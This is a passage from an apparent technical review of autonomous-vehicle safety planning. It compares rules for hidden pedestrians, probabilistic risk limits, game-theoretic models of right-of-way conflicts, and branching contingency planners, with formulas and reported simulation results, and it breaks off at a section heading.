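Graubohm and colleagues consider these positions contradictory. Calling slow driving too defensive suggests that hidden pedestrians should hardly affect a car's speed, but the condition on average speed may require the car to drive below 10 km/h near parked cars before anybody appears. They add that Mobileye doesn't say what assumptions led to the conditions or how much risk remains.

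The criticism seems right. Even if the assumption governs how a car drives and the conditions govern who is to blame afterwards, the two should agree, because RSS defines responsibility as a failure to respond properly. They don't agree now, since a car could obey the rule on hidden pedestrians and still be responsible for hitting one. Mobileye's public statements don't settle the matter. Its *AVs and the Drive for Pedestrian Safety* states that RSS accounts for people who appear from between parked cars, which is true under either reading.

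SFF assumes the opposite, that somebody is behind the van and moving at a reasonable speed, so the car slows down or keeps further away. If a pedestrian does step out suddenly, Nistér and colleagues require the car to brake, even if the pedestrian's light is red and a collision is inevitable. How the car passes the van depends on what speed counts as reasonable for a hidden child. If the child is assumed to walk, the car could pass fairly normally with enough room, but if the child is assumed to sprint, the car would have to slow almost to a halt. Graubohm and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's paper does not disclose these assumptions either.

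### The cost of caution

Graubohm and colleagues worked out what consistent caution would cost. They treat every hiding place large enough for a person as occupied by someone about to cross. If the nearest possible collision point is $\Delta s$ metres ahead, the car must stay below

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(t_R a)^2 + 2a\,\Delta s} - t_R a,$$

where $t_R$ is its reaction time and $a$ is its braking. This is the speed from which it can just stop in time, and for the child 12 metres ahead it gives the 9.9 m/s found above. The limit applies only while a pedestrian could still get in front of the car before the car has passed.

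In one simulation, a car had to pass three parked motorhomes with 32.5 centimetres to spare on a narrow street with a speed limit of 30 km/h. The moderate assumptions were a pedestrian walking at 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of one second and braking at 6.5 m/s². The extreme version combined sprinting pedestrians, slow reactions and black ice.

| | Ignoring hidden people | Moderate assumptions | Extreme assumptions |
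|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest speed limit calculated | None | 0.46 m/s | 0.0064 m/s |
| Average speed past the motorhomes | 8.33 m/s | 2.86 m/s | 0.52 m/s |
| Time for the whole stretch | 16.8 s | 29.1 s | 76.0 s |

Even with moderate assumptions, the car braked uncomfortably to a near standstill at each motorhome. It still wouldn't have avoided every collision, because a child might run instead of walking, jump out of a parked vehicle, or run into the car's side.

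The main objection to requiring a car to avoid every possible emergency is that so much caution would make driving impractical. Koopman and colleagues write that if cars assumed every parked vehicle hid a child who would run out at the worst moment, city streets would have "gridlock 24 hours a day". A car that crawls along an ordinary street also gives drivers behind it a reason to overtake, which creates new risks.

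The reply works only against a demand for certainty. The simulated street was deliberately difficult, and many useful precautions cause little delay. In the example with the van, driving 50 metres at 8 m/s instead of 13 m/s adds 2.4 seconds. Leaving more room at the side can add even less. Under the moderate assumptions, a car travelling at 30 km/h needs 13.7 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.6 seconds at that speed. A pedestrian walks 2.6 metres in that time, so a car that passes at least 2.6 metres from the parked vehicle doesn't have to slow down in advance for a walking pedestrian. For a child running at 10 km/h, the car would have to leave about 4.6 metres.

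A car often can't find that much room at the last moment, especially with oncoming traffic, so it may have to wait for a gap or choose another lane in advance. Graubohm and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't decide alone which of the remaining collisions are acceptable. They want a public debate, and suggest that cities could remove hiding places next to the road.

### Limiting the risk instead of excluding it

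A planner can estimate how likely it is that somebody hidden from view will step out, instead of ignoring hidden people or assuming that one is always about to appear. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a junction where a parked truck hides pedestrians.

An ordinary invariant is of little use here, because the car can't check a condition on the position of somebody it can't see. Wang and colleagues use a probability instead. Let $\Psi$ be the chance, given what the car can observe, that it will get through the next ten seconds without a collision. The engineers choose a tolerated risk $\epsilon$, and every command must satisfy

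$$\frac{d\Psi}{dt} \ge -\alpha\,\bigl(\Psi - (1-\epsilon)\bigr).$$

The left side is the expected rate of change of the chance of safety, and $\alpha$ is a positive number, set to 0.2 in the main tests. If the tolerated risk is 5 percent and the chance of safety is currently 99 percent, the chance may fall by at most 0.8 percentage points per second. At 95 percent it may not fall, and below that it must rise. Wang and colleagues prove that if the chance of safety starts at or above the threshold and the car always obeys the condition, the chance never falls below the threshold.

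The proof assumes that a suitable command exists. Unlike in SFF, one may not exist, and Wang and colleagues suggest relaxing the limits when that happens.

$\Psi$ was estimated by simulating the junction many times from different positions and speeds, and the results were stored in a table. While driving, the software looks up the current risk in this table. If the risk is too high, the software finds the acceleration that satisfies the condition and is closest to the planner's command. In practice, the car slows down as it approaches the truck, then speeds up once going through is safer than staying.

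They compared this with five other methods in the CARLA simulator. Averaged over their five combinations of starting position and speed, with 50 runs each, the results were:

| Method | Runs without a collision | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on risk | 99% | 21.6 s |
| Brake whenever there is any hidden risk | 99% | 37.7 s |
| Always stop at the junction, then go | 96% | 29.9 s |
| Plan for the worst hidden pedestrian | 89% | 33.6 s |
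| Hold a steady speed until a pedestrian is visible | 80% | 17.7 s |
| TransFuser, a learned driver | 63% | 22.6 s |

The driver that limited its risk was as safe as the one that braked at every hidden risk, and took a little over half the time. This is good evidence that a car can reduce its exposure to risk without stopping at every parked truck. The steady-speed driver also braked when it saw a pedestrian, but it was often going too fast by then.

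The comparison gives the new method an advantage, though. Wang and colleagues built its table from simulations of the same junction, in which pedestrians appeared with the same probabilities as in the test and always walked at 1 m/s. TransFuser was not prepared in this way. The method that planned for the worst-case pedestrian collided partly because it used an inaccurate model of the car. The guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate of how often people step out from behind a particular truck, and on a real street nobody knows that exactly.

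Wang and colleagues also set the tolerated risk at 5 or 10 percent, far above anything a city would accept. The car did better than this, with two collisions in 250 runs, even though pedestrians emerged every few seconds, making the test harder than most streets. But 50 runs without a collision can't rule out a true collision rate of about 6 percent, so tests of this size couldn't confirm a much stricter limit.

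The "long-term" safety limit applies separately to each ten-second stretch of driving, so a car that passes 20 such junctions a day may take the tolerated risk 20 times. To limit the risk over a whole day, the planner would also have to account for how many of these junctions are on the route.

*DRIFT* (Wang, Shu and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that calculates a risk value for each place and moment in the scene, using an equation like those that describe how heat or smoke spreads. Fast vehicles, merging lanes and the hidden areas behind large vehicles add risk, which the equation then spreads along the road. Compared with selected earlier methods, DRIFT cut the delay in responding to hidden hazards by 52 percent. In synthetic scenarios with blocked views, it lowered the rate of near-collisions by only 2.1 percent.

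## Strategies in right-of-way conflicts

When two road users can see each other, each can react to the other. In the left-turn example, the oncoming driver may brake when the self-driving car pulls out, or speed up to discourage the turn, and the car may then change its plan. To predict how such an encounter will end, a planner needs a model of how both decide. Many engineers take that model from game theory.

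### A traffic conflict as a game

A game has players, the options open to each player, and payoffs, which are numbers that rate every outcome for every player. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023), in *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, give the example of a driver who wants to turn right while another car approaches. If the other car speeds up, waiting scores 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for progress, and turning scores −0.9 and 1. A driver who gives safety a weight of $w$ and progress a weight of $1-w$ will wait if

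$$0.5w + 0.1(1-w) \;\ge\; -0.9w + 1(1-w),$$

which means a safety weight of at least 0.39. The scores are different if the other car slows down, so the driver can't work out the best choice without considering what the other driver will do.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) points out that many driving situations have several equilibria. "You go and I wait" and "I go and you wait" can both be equilibria, and if two drivers act on different equilibria, they both go or both wait.

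Some equilibria also rest on empty threats. Take these invented payoffs for an unprotected left turn:

| What happens | Turning car's payoff | Oncoming driver's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The car waits | 1 | 3 |
| The car turns and the driver brakes | 3 | 1 |
| The car turns and the driver doesn't brake | −10 | −10 |

If the oncoming driver's strategy is never to brake, the car does best to wait. The driver then never has to carry out the threat, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But the threat isn't believable, because a driver who finds a car in the lane would rather brake than crash. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* rules out such threats by requiring every strategy to be the best choice from each point in the game onwards, including points the players never reach. A planner finds one by working backwards. If the car turns, the driver will brake, so the car's payoff is 3 from turning and 1 from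 waiting. The car therefore turns, even though the oncoming driver has the right of way.

This strategy is an equilibrium, but it is safe only if the driver notices the car. If the driver fails to brake with probability $q$, turning has an average payoff of $3 - 13q$, which is higher than the payoff from waiting as long as $q$ is below about 15 percent. If the payoff for a crash were −10,000 instead of −10, that threshold would be about 1 in 5,000. The safety of a game-theoretic planner therefore depends heavily on the payoffs its engineers choose.

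*Level-k reasoning* makes weaker assumptions about people. A level-0 driver follows a simple rule without considering how others reason. A level-1 driver assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and chooses the best reply, a level-2 driver replies to level-1 drivers, and so on. In the *quantal* version, drivers also make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lower their payoff more. The probability of choosing action $a$ is proportional to $e^{\lambda u(a)}$, where $u(a)$ is its payoff and $\lambda$ is the driver's precision. A driver with a precision of 1 picks the better of two options 73 percent of the time if their payoffs differ by one point.

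### The taxonomy of 2021

Planners built on these ideas can produce very different driving, and Sarkar and colleagues wanted a shared vocabulary for it. Their taxonomy covers intersections and roundabouts, where routes cross at a fixed place, and leaves out lane changes. It sorts strategies by what a road user first does about the right of way:

- *Adherence* means following the priority rule. A road user with the right of way goes, and one without it waits.
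- *Relinquishment* means having the right of way but waiting to let the other go.
- *Violation* means going without the right of way.

Each of these strategies is *responsive* if the road user later changes course or speed because of what the other road user does, and *unresponsive* otherwise. For example, when a car begins to turn across a crossing where a pedestrian has the right of way, the pedestrian's adherence is unresponsive if they walk on at a steady pace and responsive if they slow down, stop or hurry across because of the car. The driver can't tell from the steady walking alone whether the pedestrian hasn't seen the car or has seen it and is counting on the driver to stop.

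Road users may also accelerate hard to deter others. Sarkar and colleagues call this *assertive* adherence if the road user has the right of way and *aggressive* violation if not. In one of their examples, a driver with the right of way starts a right turn aggressively to deter a driver turning left, then eases off once the other driver gives way.

*Flexible path execution* means taking a different path to the same destination. A road user can do this as a first move or a later one, with or without the right of way. Sarkar and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian and a turning car that both set off, then stop for each other. The pedestrian then gets past by walking round the back of the car.

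When both are stopped, they are in a *deadlock*. Sarkar and colleagues treat this as an intermediate outcome instead of a strategy, because it results from the two strategies together. It ends when one of them goes or takes another path. If both go at once, they may have to stop again.

### From "wait" and "proceed" to a category

To classify a planner's output, Sarkar and colleagues label each stretch of trajectory as "wait" or "proceed". The order of the labels determines the category:

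| Sequence | With the right of way | Without the right of way |
|---|---|---|
| Only "wait" | Unresponsive relinquishment | Unresponsive adherence |
| "Wait" first, "proceed" later | Responsive relinquishment | Responsive adherence |
| Only "proceed" | Unresponsive adherence | Unresponsive violation |
| "Proceed" first, "wait" later | Responsive adherence | Responsive violation |

For example, a pedestrian with the right of way who steps out, pauses for a turning car and then walks on has the sequence "proceed, wait, proceed", which is responsive adherence. A car without the right of way that waits twice and then turns has the sequence "wait, wait, proceed", which is also responsive adherence. The same sequence from the pedestrian would be responsive relinquishment.

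The mapping is simple enough to automate, but it loses information. When the left-turning driver mentioned earlier speeds up to avoid being stranded in the intersection, Sarkar and colleagues call this responsive violation. But both parts of the manoeuvre count as "proceed", so the table classifies it as unresponsive. They suggest a finer mapping could use the trajectories themselves.

A more serious problem is that a car that blocks the oncoming lane can get the same label as one that leaves it open. In the blocked left turn, the car sets off, keeps going and stops with its rear in the oncoming lane. Its sequence is "proceed, proceed, wait", a responsive violation. A car that sets off, sees the oncoming driver speed up and stops short of the lane gets the same label. The first car also stopped because of the queue in the side street, not because of the oncoming driver.

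Recorded traffic confirms that timing is a poor guide to who is reacting to whom. *Choose Your Game Wisely* (Li, Nie et al., 2026) extracted nearly 12,000 encounters between vehicles from six datasets and checked whether one vehicle's change of speed led to a new change by the other within two seconds. This happened in about 41 percent of the cases that could be assessed. In the rest, the other vehicle had already begun to change its speed.

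### The simulations

Sarkar and colleagues used the taxonomy to compare two kinds of planner on a map of a New York City intersection. In 1,250 games, a pedestrian with the right of way had just stepped onto a crossing as a car was about to turn right across it. In 2,500 games, a car with the right of way had just begun a right turn while another was about to turn left into its path. At each 1.3-second step, each player chose a trajectory without seeing the other's choice, using the four-second horizon.

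The payoffs combined a safety score between −1 and 1, based on the smallest gap between the two trajectories, with a progress score between 0 and 1, based on the distance covered. Breaking the priority rule cost 0.25 points of safety. Each road user also had a risk tolerance $\gamma$ between −1 and 1, which decided which score counted:

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{safety}} & \text{if } u_{\text{safety}} \le -\gamma,\\ u_{\text{progress}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

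For example, a driver with a risk tolerance of 0.5 considers only progress unless the safety score is −0.5 or lower. If the score is −1, the driver considers only safety.

One planner searched for a subgame-perfect equilibrium but accepted choices within 0.1 of the best payoff. The other used quantal level-k reasoning, with all road users at level 1. Each road user assumed that the other would choose the option with the best possible outcome.

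In the pedestrian games, the ideal result, in which the pedestrian walks across steadily and the car waits, happened in about 30 percent of games under level-k reasoning and in fewer than 10 percent under the equilibrium model. Under both models, the pedestrian and the car often waited for each other until the game ended. In the games between two cars, the car with the right of way often waited while the other turned, again under both models. The equilibrium model was more likely than the level-k model to have the first car set off and then stop because the other kept coming.

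Under both models, road users with the right of way usually didn't respond to the other road user, although nobody in the simulation was distracted. Not responding can therefore be a calculated choice. Sarkar and colleagues add that a self-driving car could learn from such behaviour, since a driver who responds may be less tolerant of risk than one who doesn't.

The percentages reflect the simulation's setup more than real traffic. Every combination of risk tolerances appeared equally often, including people who cared only about safety and people who almost ignored it. The players also knew each other's risk tolerance, which no driver does. Because the games lasted only four seconds, a pedestrian who waited that long before crossing was counted as unresponsive, even though a longer game would have captured the response.

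The results also don't show which planner is safer, because Sarkar and colleagues counted strategies but did not report how many games ended in collisions or near misses. They identified the gap in strategic safety, and their taxonomy provides categories for a formal safety specification. But they left the specification to future work and did not decide which strategies a self-driving car may use.

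### Game models and recorded drivers

A game-based planner works well only if it accurately models the people it meets. Sarkar and Czarnecki tested 25 models on drone recordings of a busy intersection in Waterloo, Canada, using 12,526 games built around vehicles turning left or right. A noisy Nash equilibrium model, in which drivers usually choose the equilibrium manoeuvre and seldom make serious mistakes, fit best. This worked only if the model's drivers considered several trajectories that others might take, including extreme ones. When they considered only one per vehicle, the equilibrium model predicted new data worse than any other model. The fit also varied more between situations than between models, so no model was best in every situation.

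Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021), in *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior*, tried other models on 1,678 games from Waterloo and from intersections in Germany. They counted a match when a model could produce what the driver actually did. For left turns, the results included:

| How the model's drivers decide | Waterloo | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Wait whenever waiting is safe enough | 82% | 92% |
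| Go whenever going is safe enough | 18% | 8% |
| Accept any option that is safe enough, or as safe as the equilibrium choice | 69% | 70% |
| Reply to drivers who follow either of the first two rules | 55% | 51% |
| Quantal level-k with a precision of 1 | 18% | 38% |

The first two rules together account for every recorded left turn, but this does little to support them, because the researchers could set the driver's desired level of safety in each game to whatever produced a match, and a pair of opposite rules can explain almost anything afterwards. The low scores of the quantal model are more informative. The planner that most often produced the ideal result at the simulated crossing was also quantal, with the same precision, so its results there are weak evidence about how people would behave.

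In their 2023 paper, the same three researchers also found that people don't simply follow the priority rule. In 4,396 encounters at an intersection, a roundabout and a crossing, a model that assumed drivers always wait for others predicted real choices comparatively badly. Sarkar and colleagues also inferred how much each driver valued safety and progress. Most seemed to care almost entirely about one or the other, and where speed made a difference, faster drivers gave safety less weight. The weights are extreme partly because the method selects those that make the driver's actual choice look best.

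The order of moves also varies. In the simulations behind the taxonomy, both players moved at once, while other planners treat one driver as the leader and the other as the follower. Li and colleagues found that vehicles changed speed at about the same time in 34 to 59 percent of cases and one after the other in 34 to 55 percent, depending on the dataset and type of encounter. When they took turns, the order usually stayed the same throughout. These measurements cover only timing, so they can't show what the drivers wanted or expected.

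A model can match human drivers without driving safely, and the 2021 paper on cognitive hierarchies also tested its models as planners. In one simulated scenario, the light has just turned yellow, a left-turning car is already in the intersection, and two oncoming drivers may stop or speed through. No model caused a crash, but cars often got stuck. Sarkar and colleagues found that success depended on the turning driver accepting a low standard of safety. Drivers who insisted on a large margin tended to stay in the middle of the intersection.

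A merge shortly before an intersection was more dangerous. The planner designed to allow for many kinds of driver had one of the highest average success rates there, but it crashed in 5.3 percent of runs, compared with 0.7 percent for the safest equilibrium model. The equilibrium models had an advantage because they had access to the other driver's risk tolerance, but the comparison still shows why a planner's success rate can't replace a safety requirement.

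### Which strategies RSS and SFF would permit

Sarkar and colleagues don't say how RSS or SFF would treat each of their categories. The verdicts in this table are the author's analysis, based on the published rules of both models:

| Strategy | RSS | SFF's collision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting, with or without the right of way | Permitted for any length of time | Permitted for any length of time |
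| Going with the right of way and never braking for anybody | Forbidden once someone has pulled out and the car has room to stop | Forbidden once the claimed sets are about to overlap, unless the car has an option at least as good as braking |
| Going with the right of way and braking if necessary | Permitted | Permitted |
| Going without the right of way and not giving way | Permitted if the other driver has room to stop | Permitted while the claimed sets stay apart |
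| Going without the right of way, then stopping | Permitted on the same condition, even if the car stops in the other driver's lane | Permitted on the same condition, even if the car stops in the other driver's lane |
| Taking another path | Permitted if the car keeps its distance from everyone | Permitted if it reduces any overlap at least as much as the safety procedure |
| Staying in a deadlock | Permitted | Permitted |

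Most of the verdicts depend on distances and speeds, which the categories leave out. Violations with 60 metres and 10 metres to spare fall in the same category, but RSS may permit the first and forbid the second. A specification of strategic safety would therefore have to combine a list of approved categories with a safe distance. For instance, it could allow a car to go without priority only if nobody has to brake firmly and the car can leave the junction.

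SFF's separate yielding layer contains part of such a rule. That layer would prevent most of the violations that the collision rule permits, but the SFF proof doesn't cover it.

The models also differ on whether a turning car may speed up to avoid a conflict with an oncoming one. Accelerating may clear the lane sooner than braking would. SFF can permit this, but where RSS requires the turning car to brake, accelerating is not a proper response. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) makes a related criticism, that RSS can assign responsibility badly when a vehicle departs from the proper response and other road users benefit.

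RSS and SFF make every moving car responsive eventually, because it has to act before a collision, but they don't require it to respond early enough for others to understand it. In the taxonomy, slowing down is a way of telling the other person "I have seen you". A car that maintains its speed until the last permitted moment looks unresponsive until then, and a pedestrian may reasonably step back or freeze. The car would not be at fault under either model, even though it has caused alarm and perhaps a deadlock.

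### Later attempts to define safe interaction

Planners published since 2021 build safety into the game in several ways, but none described here classifies the taxonomy's strategies as safe or unsafe. *Decision Making in Urban Traffic* (Shu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) extracts the right of way from traffic rules, turns it into parameters for the car's behaviour, and solves for a Nash equilibrium. *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a planner that adapts to a human-driven car at an intersection. In one test the automated car slowed to about 2 m/s and kept rolling while the other car crossed, and in another it completed a left turn before the other car arrived. Both results are sensible, but they cover particular encounters and don't define what the planner must never do.

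A planner in *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) comes closer to a specification. It treats the two vehicles at an intersection as leader and follower, and its plan must satisfy

$$P\bigl(\text{the cars stay at least 1.5 car lengths apart at all } N \text{ steps}\bigr) \ge 1-\epsilon.$$

This condition applies to the whole plan instead of one action, and $\epsilon$ is the risk the engineers accept. The probability comes from a model of how the human driver will respond, so the limit is only as reliable as that model. The condition also covers only distance. A car would satisfy it even if it stopped across the oncoming lane, as long as the nearest driver was still far away and braked in time.

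In *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, Hu (2026) makes the safety check depend on the car's estimates about the other person. In the main example, a car meets someone crossing the road who may be on foot or on a Segway and may be heading for any of nine places. An ordinary worst-case filter must allow for everything the person could do, so it restricts the car heavily. Hu's filter drops a possibility once its estimated probability falls below a threshold, which is 20 percent for the choice between pedestrian and Segway rider. This lets the car drive more freely as it learns about the person.

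The danger is that the car learns the wrong thing. Hu's simulated opponent found ways to move that kept the car's beliefs close to even, so that it couldn't tell in time whom it was facing. Hu therefore certifies the filter only for situations in which the car's estimates should be reliable. The certificate comes from simulated encounters. If $k$ of $N$ independent encounters end in failure, engineers can claim a failure rate of at most $\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\beta$ when

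$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta.$$

For example, 299 encounters without a failure support the claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the probability of failure is at most 1 percent. The certificate covers a whole interaction, including the other person's responses, and in Hu's tests it allowed a considerably less restrictive filter than a standard method did. But it applies only to the simulated people used in the encounters, and failure means a collision or something similarly serious, so two road users waiting for each other indefinitely would not count as a failure.

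Proofs that rule out deadlock need stronger assumptions. *Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) proposes a protocol that all cars would follow. Traffic lights separate crossing traffic. When lane changes conflict, the cars compare how long each has gone without moving forward, and the one that has waited longest gets priority. A car may act only if every car affected could still brake safely to a stop afterwards.

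Cai and colleagues prove that these cars never collide and that, in sparse traffic, they all eventually reach their destinations. If the smallest loop of road has room for 40 cars, the proof of arrival allows at most 38 in the entire network, because a full loop could leave every car waiting for the one ahead. In simulations, the cars didn't deadlock even in denser traffic, though on two of the three maps fewer than half had arrived when the runs ended. The protocol also requires cars to tell each other their intentions and waiting times without error. It doesn't account for pedestrians or cyclists, and human drivers couldn't take part in the exchange.

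## Plans that branch on what others do

When a car overtakes a slow vehicle in the next lane, the slow vehicle may stay in its lane or move into the car's. Da (2022) uses this case in *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* to criticise a common safety test. The test computes each road user's *reachable set*, every place that road user could be at each future moment, and accepts a planned trajectory only if it avoids the whole set. Within a few seconds the slow vehicle could be in either lane, so its reachable set fills both, and the car has to brake and stay behind a vehicle that isn't in its lane. A human driver would overtake, because the vehicle can't block both lanes at once.

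Da's alternative is to plan a separate trajectory for each possible future and to check that the car can detect in time which future is happening. There is little point in proving that the last few seconds of a trajectory avoid everything, because the car will have more information by then and will have replanned.

### The two requirements

Comprehensive Reactive Safety (CRS) starts from a set of futures, $F$. Each future $f$ describes how all other road users move until the end of the planning horizon. A strategy $\sigma$ gives a trajectory $\sigma(f)$ for each future and must meet two requirements.

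The first prevents the car from reacting to something it can't know yet. Let $\delta$ be the sensing delay, the time between a change in the traffic and the moment when the software has recognised it. For any two futures $f$ and $g$ and any time $t$,

$$\text{if } f \text{ and } g \text{ are identical up to } t-\delta, \text{ then } \sigma(f)(t) = \sigma(g)(t).$$

Suppose the slow vehicle starts to move across after 2 seconds in one future and stays in its lane in the other. With a sensing delay of 0.1 seconds, the car's two trajectories must be the same for the first 2.1 seconds.

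The second requirement is that the trajectory $\sigma(f)$ never touches a road user who moves as $f$ describes. This is much weaker than requiring the trajectory to avoid every reachable set, because it may still cause a collision in some other future.

Da proves that a car following such a strategy has no collision within the planning horizon. Let $f^*$ be the future in $F$ that actually happens. At time $t$ the car has observed the traffic up to $t-\delta$, and several futures besides $f^*$ may still fit what it has observed. By the first requirement, the trajectories for all of these futures, including $f^*$, put the car in the same place at time $t$. The car therefore follows $\sigma(f^*)$ without needing to know which future will happen, and $\sigma(f^*)$ is free of collisions by the second requirement.

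Like CRS, RSS doesn't require a collision-free trajectory, and it would let the car overtake at a safe lateral distance. Da therefore isn't quite right to describe the check on a whole trajectory as universal among safety frameworks for self-driving cars. But RSS prescribes the response to danger, while CRS lets the planner design a different response for each future. CRS is also a condition on a whole strategy, and Sarkar and colleagues had said a year earlier that this kind of condition was missing.

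### When waiting to decide is safe

Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s is 25 metres from the path of a pedestrian who may cross. Its strategy is to hold its speed until the pedestrian's intention is clear, then brake if the pedestrian is crossing and drive on if not. If the intention is clear after 1.3 seconds, including sensing delay, the car has covered 13 metres and has 12 left. Braking at 5 m/s² takes 10 metres, so waiting to decide is safe. Continuing at constant speed regardless would be unsafe, because the car would reach the pedestrian's path after 2.5 seconds even if the pedestrian was on it. A fixed plan to stop would be safe, but the car would also stop for people who were only standing at the kerb.

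The result depends on when the information arrives:

| When the intention becomes clear | Distance left | If the pedestrian crosses |
|---|---|---|
| After 1.3 s | 12 m | The car stops 2 m short |
| After 1.5 s | 10 m | The car stops just in time |
| After 1.6 s | 9 m | The car reaches the pedestrian's path at 3.2 m/s |
| After 2 s | 5 m | The car reaches the pedestrian's path at 7.1 m/s |
| After 2 s, if the car has slowed at 1 m/s² from the start | 7 m | The car stops 0.6 m short |

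In the last row, the car slows gently before it knows whether it needs to, which gives it enough time to find out. How long the car can wait also depends on grip. On a wet road where it can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 metres to stop, and even 1.3 seconds is too long to wait.

The *branching time* is the moment when the planned trajectories diverge. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) states that, in general, such a plan is safe only if the robot is certain enough by the branching time to choose the right branch. *RACP* (2024) describes a planner of this type and reports 100 simulated runs at each of several branching times. The highest risk in any run rose as the branching time got shorter.

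### Tests of Comprehensive Reactive Safety

Da built a planner that stores its strategy as a tree. All the trajectories share the trunk, and a new branch starts 0.1 seconds after the futures diverge. The comparison planner used the same predictions but had to find a single trajectory that avoided every reachable set. Each planner drove 100 variations of four simulated situations, and Da repeated the first two batches ten times.

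| Result | One trajectory | Branching plan |
|---|---|---|
| Goes first at an intersection without signals | 11.6% | 35.6% |
| Goes first when an oncoming vehicle may turn left across its path | 33.8% | 57.4% |
| Overtakes a slow vehicle that may change lanes | 0% | 100% |
| Average speed in the overtaking test | 5.0 m/s | 9.9 m/s |
| Merges into a tight row of vehicles before the fourth has passed | 30% | 88% |
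| Collides in the merging test | 16% | 5% |

The branching planner had no collisions in the first three situations. In the merging test, some scripted vehicles closed in on the car, with one braking in front of it while the next kept coming. Da considers some of these movements unrealistic or malicious.

The gain in progress is large, and it seems to come from branching, since both planners used the same predictions. The evidence about safety is weaker. The other vehicles mostly chose between two scripted actions, and going first is not necessarily safe or desirable. The comparison planner was about as cautious as a planner can be, so the tests don't show how CRS compares with RSS or with an ordinary planner behind a runtime filter.

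### Keeping a fallback available

Planning for events that may or may not happen is called *contingency planning*. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), divides it into two approaches. *Reactive* methods wait until the car has observed or reliably inferred the event, then switch to a prepared response. *Proactive* methods keep several responses possible while the outcome is still open. CRS is proactive by this definition, despite its name.

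The branching time connects the two approaches. If it is zero, the car already knows what is happening and only has to respond. If it lies beyond the planning horizon, the car needs a single plan that works in every future, the kind Da objects to.

Each approach can reduce the other's weakness. A reactive method fails if the car recognises the event too late to prevent a collision. A proactive plan covers only a few seconds and does not guarantee safety after that. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend combining them, so that each branch ends in a state from which a known manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop, keeps the car safe indefinitely. That final state then belongs to an invariant set of the kind RSS relies on.

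The planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) applies this at every step of the plan. It keeps a candidate step only if the step avoids collisions in the expected future and leaves the car able to carry out a fallback that is safe whatever the others do. If no candidate passes, the car executes the fallback it checked in the previous cycle. A safe option therefore always exists, provided the car started with one and the reachable sets contain everything the others might do.

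Nyberg and colleagues tested this on a crest, where a car with a target speed of 15 m/s can see 50 metres ahead at first and only 15 metres at the top. With braking at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, it can stop within 15 metres only from about 11 m/s. They compared three versions of the planner:

- Without any allowance for what lay behind the crest, the car held its speed and couldn't stop for a stationary vehicle there.
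- With a filter added, the car drove normally for two seconds and then made an emergency stop, whether or not a vehicle was there. If the road was clear, it accelerated hard until the filter restricted it again.
- With the fallback built into the plan, the car slowed in advance, the filter never had to step in, and the car could still stop in time.

The second and third versions were equally safe, but only the third drove in a way that passengers and following drivers would accept. This was one simulated scene with perfect sensors and no steering, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often the mechanism would help in traffic.

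A branching plan also depends on working sensors, because a car that loses them after making the plan can no longer choose between the branches. Da acknowledges this and proposes a separate emergency mode. In the pedestrian example, a car that loses its sensors within the first 1.5 seconds can still brake to a stop in time. But a car halfway through overtaking may have no course that is safe in every future.

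### Two recent planners

The planner in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to predict six possible movements for each road user. For each prediction, the planner computes a *corridor*, the region of space and time in which the car can drive if that prediction comes true. It merges corridors that overlap heavily by keeping only the part they share, so a plan inside the merged corridor is safe under both predictions. Each remaining corridor becomes one branch of the plan.

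They ran 100 simulated merges among three other vehicles, with these results:

| Planner | Completed | Abandoned | Collisions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only for the most likely prediction | 87% | 7% | 6% | 36 ms |
| Makes one plan for four predictions | 87% | 13% | 0% | 64 ms |
| Makes a branch for each of four predictions | 92% | 7% | 1% | 233 ms |
| Makes two branches from merged corridors | 96% | 4% | 0% | 64 ms |

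Ignoring the less likely predictions led to collisions, and covering them all with one plan led to abandoned merges. Apart from computing time, the differences between the two branching planners are small enough to be chance. A true collision rate of about 3 percent could still produce no collisions in 100 runs.

Bouzidi and colleagues also describe a turn at an intersection with 12 other road users. The planner estimated that it needed 1.7 seconds to be sure which prediction was right, but it could keep both corridors open for only 0.9 seconds. It replaced the more ambitious corridor with a cautious one that allowed the longer wait, and the car completed the turn. A version without this check failed to cross safely.

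The second planner learns how cautious to be about each driver. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, compute two four-second trajectories that must be the same for the first 0.4 seconds. One assumes that other vehicles keep their speed, while the other avoids everywhere they could go if their acceleration stays within a learned range. In the tests, this range started at only ±0.2 m/s² along the road, and the software widened it whenever a driver's acceleration fell outside it.

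In their simulations, the car averaged 19.3 m/s with no collisions. A version that always allowed for accelerations of 3 m/s² also had none, but averaged 15.8 m/s. A version that relied on the constant-speed prediction alone averaged 19.9 m/s and collided in 27.27 percent of runs. Three collisions in 11 runs would give that percentage, so the test may have been very small. The extra speed reduced the smallest distance to another vehicle from 6.5 metres with the fixed range to 1.5 metres with the learned one.

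### A future the planner left out

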